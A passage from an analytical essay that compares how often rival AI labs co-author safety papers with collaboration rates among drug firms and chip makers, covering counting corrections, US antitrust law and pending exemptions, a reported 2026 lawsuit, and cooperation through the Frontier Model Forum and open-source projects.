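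The counting rules also differ. Rafols and colleagues counted every paper with a drug firm's name on it, whereas Delaney and colleagues left out papers led by outsiders unless a lab had put them on its website. Outsiders led two of the four known joint papers by AI labs. By 2009, outsiders also led about two-thirds of the papers that drug firms wrote with partners. If they led a similar share of the papers that rival drug firms wrote together, applying Delaney and colleagues' rule could have cut the drug firms' rate by more than half.

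Of the three arguments, this one is the most convincing about the rate itself. It is still worth working out how better data would change the comparison, because some corrections are much larger than the differences between the industries.

### Corrections that could reverse the answer

Each of the three AI labs has only two possible partners, while each drug firm had 14. Three average drug firms would have shared about 146 of their 33,000 papers, or 0.4 per cent, assuming each joint paper involved only two of the 15 firms. The AI labs' rate of 1.25 per cent is high by comparison. But this is weak evidence that the labs write together unusually often, because three drug firms with only 80 papers between them would have had at least one joint paper about 30 per cent of the time.

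Correcting for chance has the opposite effect, because AI safety is a small field. An average lab wrote 3.3 per cent of the safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, whereas an average drug firm wrote only about 0.3 per cent of the papers in its field. Two labs are therefore much more likely to appear on the same paper by coincidence. The drug firms had at least 1.3 times as many pairings as chance would produce. At that ratio, the three labs would have about ten pairings on their roughly 225 conference papers:

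1.3 × 7.4 ≈ 9.6 pairings, and 9.6 / 225 ≈ 4 per cent

So the labs would match the drug firms at a rate of 0.4 per cent under one correction and about 4 per cent under the other. The second correction is better in principle because it allows for the firms' size as well as their number. But using it requires a count of the labs' actual pairings at the conferences.

Leaving research unpublished could raise or lower the rate. Suppose a lab finishes 100 safety papers, two of them with a rival. If it publishes both joint papers but only half of the others, the joint share rises from 2 per cent to almost 4 per cent. If it publishes all the others but only one joint paper, the share falls to about 1 per cent. Both are plausible, since a co-author at another company may press for publication or object to it.

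The conference count has a more predictable bias because it leaves out reports on the labs' own websites. If 3 per cent of the labs' conference papers were joint, and the labs published as many in-house reports as conference papers, joint papers would make up only 1.5 per cent of their whole output.

**Position papers.** Papers that argue for a policy or line of research raise the AI rate, and leaving them out has the largest effect of all. The only known joint paper from 2022 to mid-2024 is a position paper, so the rate for that period would fall from 1.25 per cent to zero. Among the four recent papers, the number of pairings between the three labs would fall from ten to one. But it would be unfair to remove papers with dozens of authors from the AI count alone, because the drug firms' total includes large clinical papers on which two firms may have had just as little contact.

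**Changes of employer.** A researcher who moves between labs can also raise the rate. If two of the 80 papers were joint, but one listed two labs only because an author had changed jobs, excluding it would halve the rate from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent. Chemists and chip engineers changed jobs too, so this correction affects the comparison only if AI researchers move between rivals more often.

The labs' rate covers only safety papers, while the older industries' rates cover papers on every subject. If rivals share safety research more readily than other work, the comparison makes the labs look more cooperative than they are. The size of this effect is unknown. If drug firms wrote together twice as often on safety as on everything else, their rate for safety papers would be about 2 to 6 per cent, and a rate of 1.25 per cent for the labs would look low.

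However, safety may not be the AI subject on which companies collaborate most widely. In Strauss and colleagues' data, outsiders had a smaller part in companies' safety papers than in the companies' other papers on generative AI.

### Does competition law keep the labs apart?

A low rate could also reflect legal advice rather than the labs' own reluctance. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Companies that lose a private antitrust lawsuit may have to pay three times the damage they caused.

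The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later extended to joint production, reduced these risks for research. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and that the Act limits damages to the actual loss. Qualifying work can include experiments, prototype tests and exchanges of research information. The Act does not cover agreements to restrict output.

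All of Lim's chip articles date from after the Act, so the 1.3 per cent rate already reflects the easier rules. AI labs can in principle use the same law, but it may suit them less well than it did SEMATECH. To limit the damages they might owe, companies must notify the government of their joint venture. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this procedure generally won't help AI researchers, because they often need to contact a competitor quickly and without a formal contract. Companies can also ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advance opinion, but the answer often takes months. A consortium with its own staff and budget could handle these procedures more easily than two researchers who want to write a paper.

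The general guidance is also out of date. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they had issued in 2000. They asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026 and were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among the groups that asked the agencies to protect joint work on AI safety and security.

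In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would go further, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about certain AI risks, including weapons development and loss of human control, if they did so in good faith and almost entirely for that purpose. They could also agree to delay the development or release of a model if they first notified the Justice Department. In court, the companies would have to prove they met these conditions. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports a separate attempt to pass a narrow exemption as part of the annual defence bill.

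By September the legal argument was mainly about slowing AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes how the argument reached the courts. Amodei had written that some safety discussions between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (also reported in the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

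On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) mentions possible harm to paying subscribers.

The complaint says that Congress has passed no exemption, and it relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements. It does not concern joint research, but company lawyers may now be warier of any public sign of cooperation with a competitor, including a joint paper.

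American officials have shown little sympathy for an exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust protection, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning keeping competitors out, according to another Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But officials have not ruled out every joint project. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official says that enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

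Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts on its panel opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One panellist pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

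### Who says the law deters the labs?

Much of the evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation comes from the labs and from people who want to change the law. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), also describes concern inside the labs about attracting regulators' attention.

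According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in private that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they don't cooperate more. It also cites a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI argued that cautious legal teams were unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees without guidance or legal protection. These accounts are plausible, but the labs would benefit from an exemption, and the Just Security article's writers had advised the Senate bill's sponsors.

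Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues instead in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves the labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The legal risk also depends on what the labs do together. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead explains that a lab which pauses development on its own runs little risk, because it has made no agreement. A formal agreement to pause is much riskier, since a court could treat it as a limit on output and therefore automatically illegal. Safety might not be accepted as a defence, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' association, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

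A joint paper on a research method does not limit what either company sells, so it should carry much less legal risk than a pause. Researchers at the three labs signed joint papers in 2023, 2025 and 2026 without an exemption. The law is therefore unlikely to be the main reason such papers are rare. It may do more to prevent joint research on unreleased models. Felstead suggests this could be why, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public, although both companies also had commercial reasons to protect unreleased ones.

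Any legal effect on joint papers may not be limited to AI either. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that legal uncertainty matters especially in AI, semiconductors and pharmaceuticals. If it discourages joint papers about equally in all three industries, it would lower their rates without changing the comparison much.

### Cooperation without a joint paper

Some cooperation between the labs goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security reports that the Forum has organised several efforts to share information among its members. SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members.

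A paper published under the Forum's name looks like the work of a single organisation, as SEMATECH's papers did. Counting the Forum's January 2026 brief on monitoring models' reasoning would raise the number of known joint papers from four to five. But a company can belong to the Forum without helping to write a particular brief, so an analyst would need to know who worked on it.

The Forum has not removed the obstacles to working with a competitor. Its members share the problem of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published information about Chinese labs that were doing this on a large scale. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter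 it.

Labs can also learn from papers that a competitor publishes alone, as chip makers learned from IBM's papers on copper. Amodei describes publishing safety methods that other companies could adopt as part of Anthropic's strategy. None of this learning would appear in a count of joint papers.

Rivals also work together on open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Meta developed PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, and in 2022 transferred it to a foundation whose founding members included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Engineers at one company can improve code that a competitor wrote, and the project's public history usually records who made each change.

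Most of this software is for building and using AI in general, so including it would probably raise measured cooperation between AI companies overall more than measured cooperation on safety. An exception is the software for tracing how a model reaches an answer, which draws on work by Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers at any lab can now build on it without a co-author from either company.
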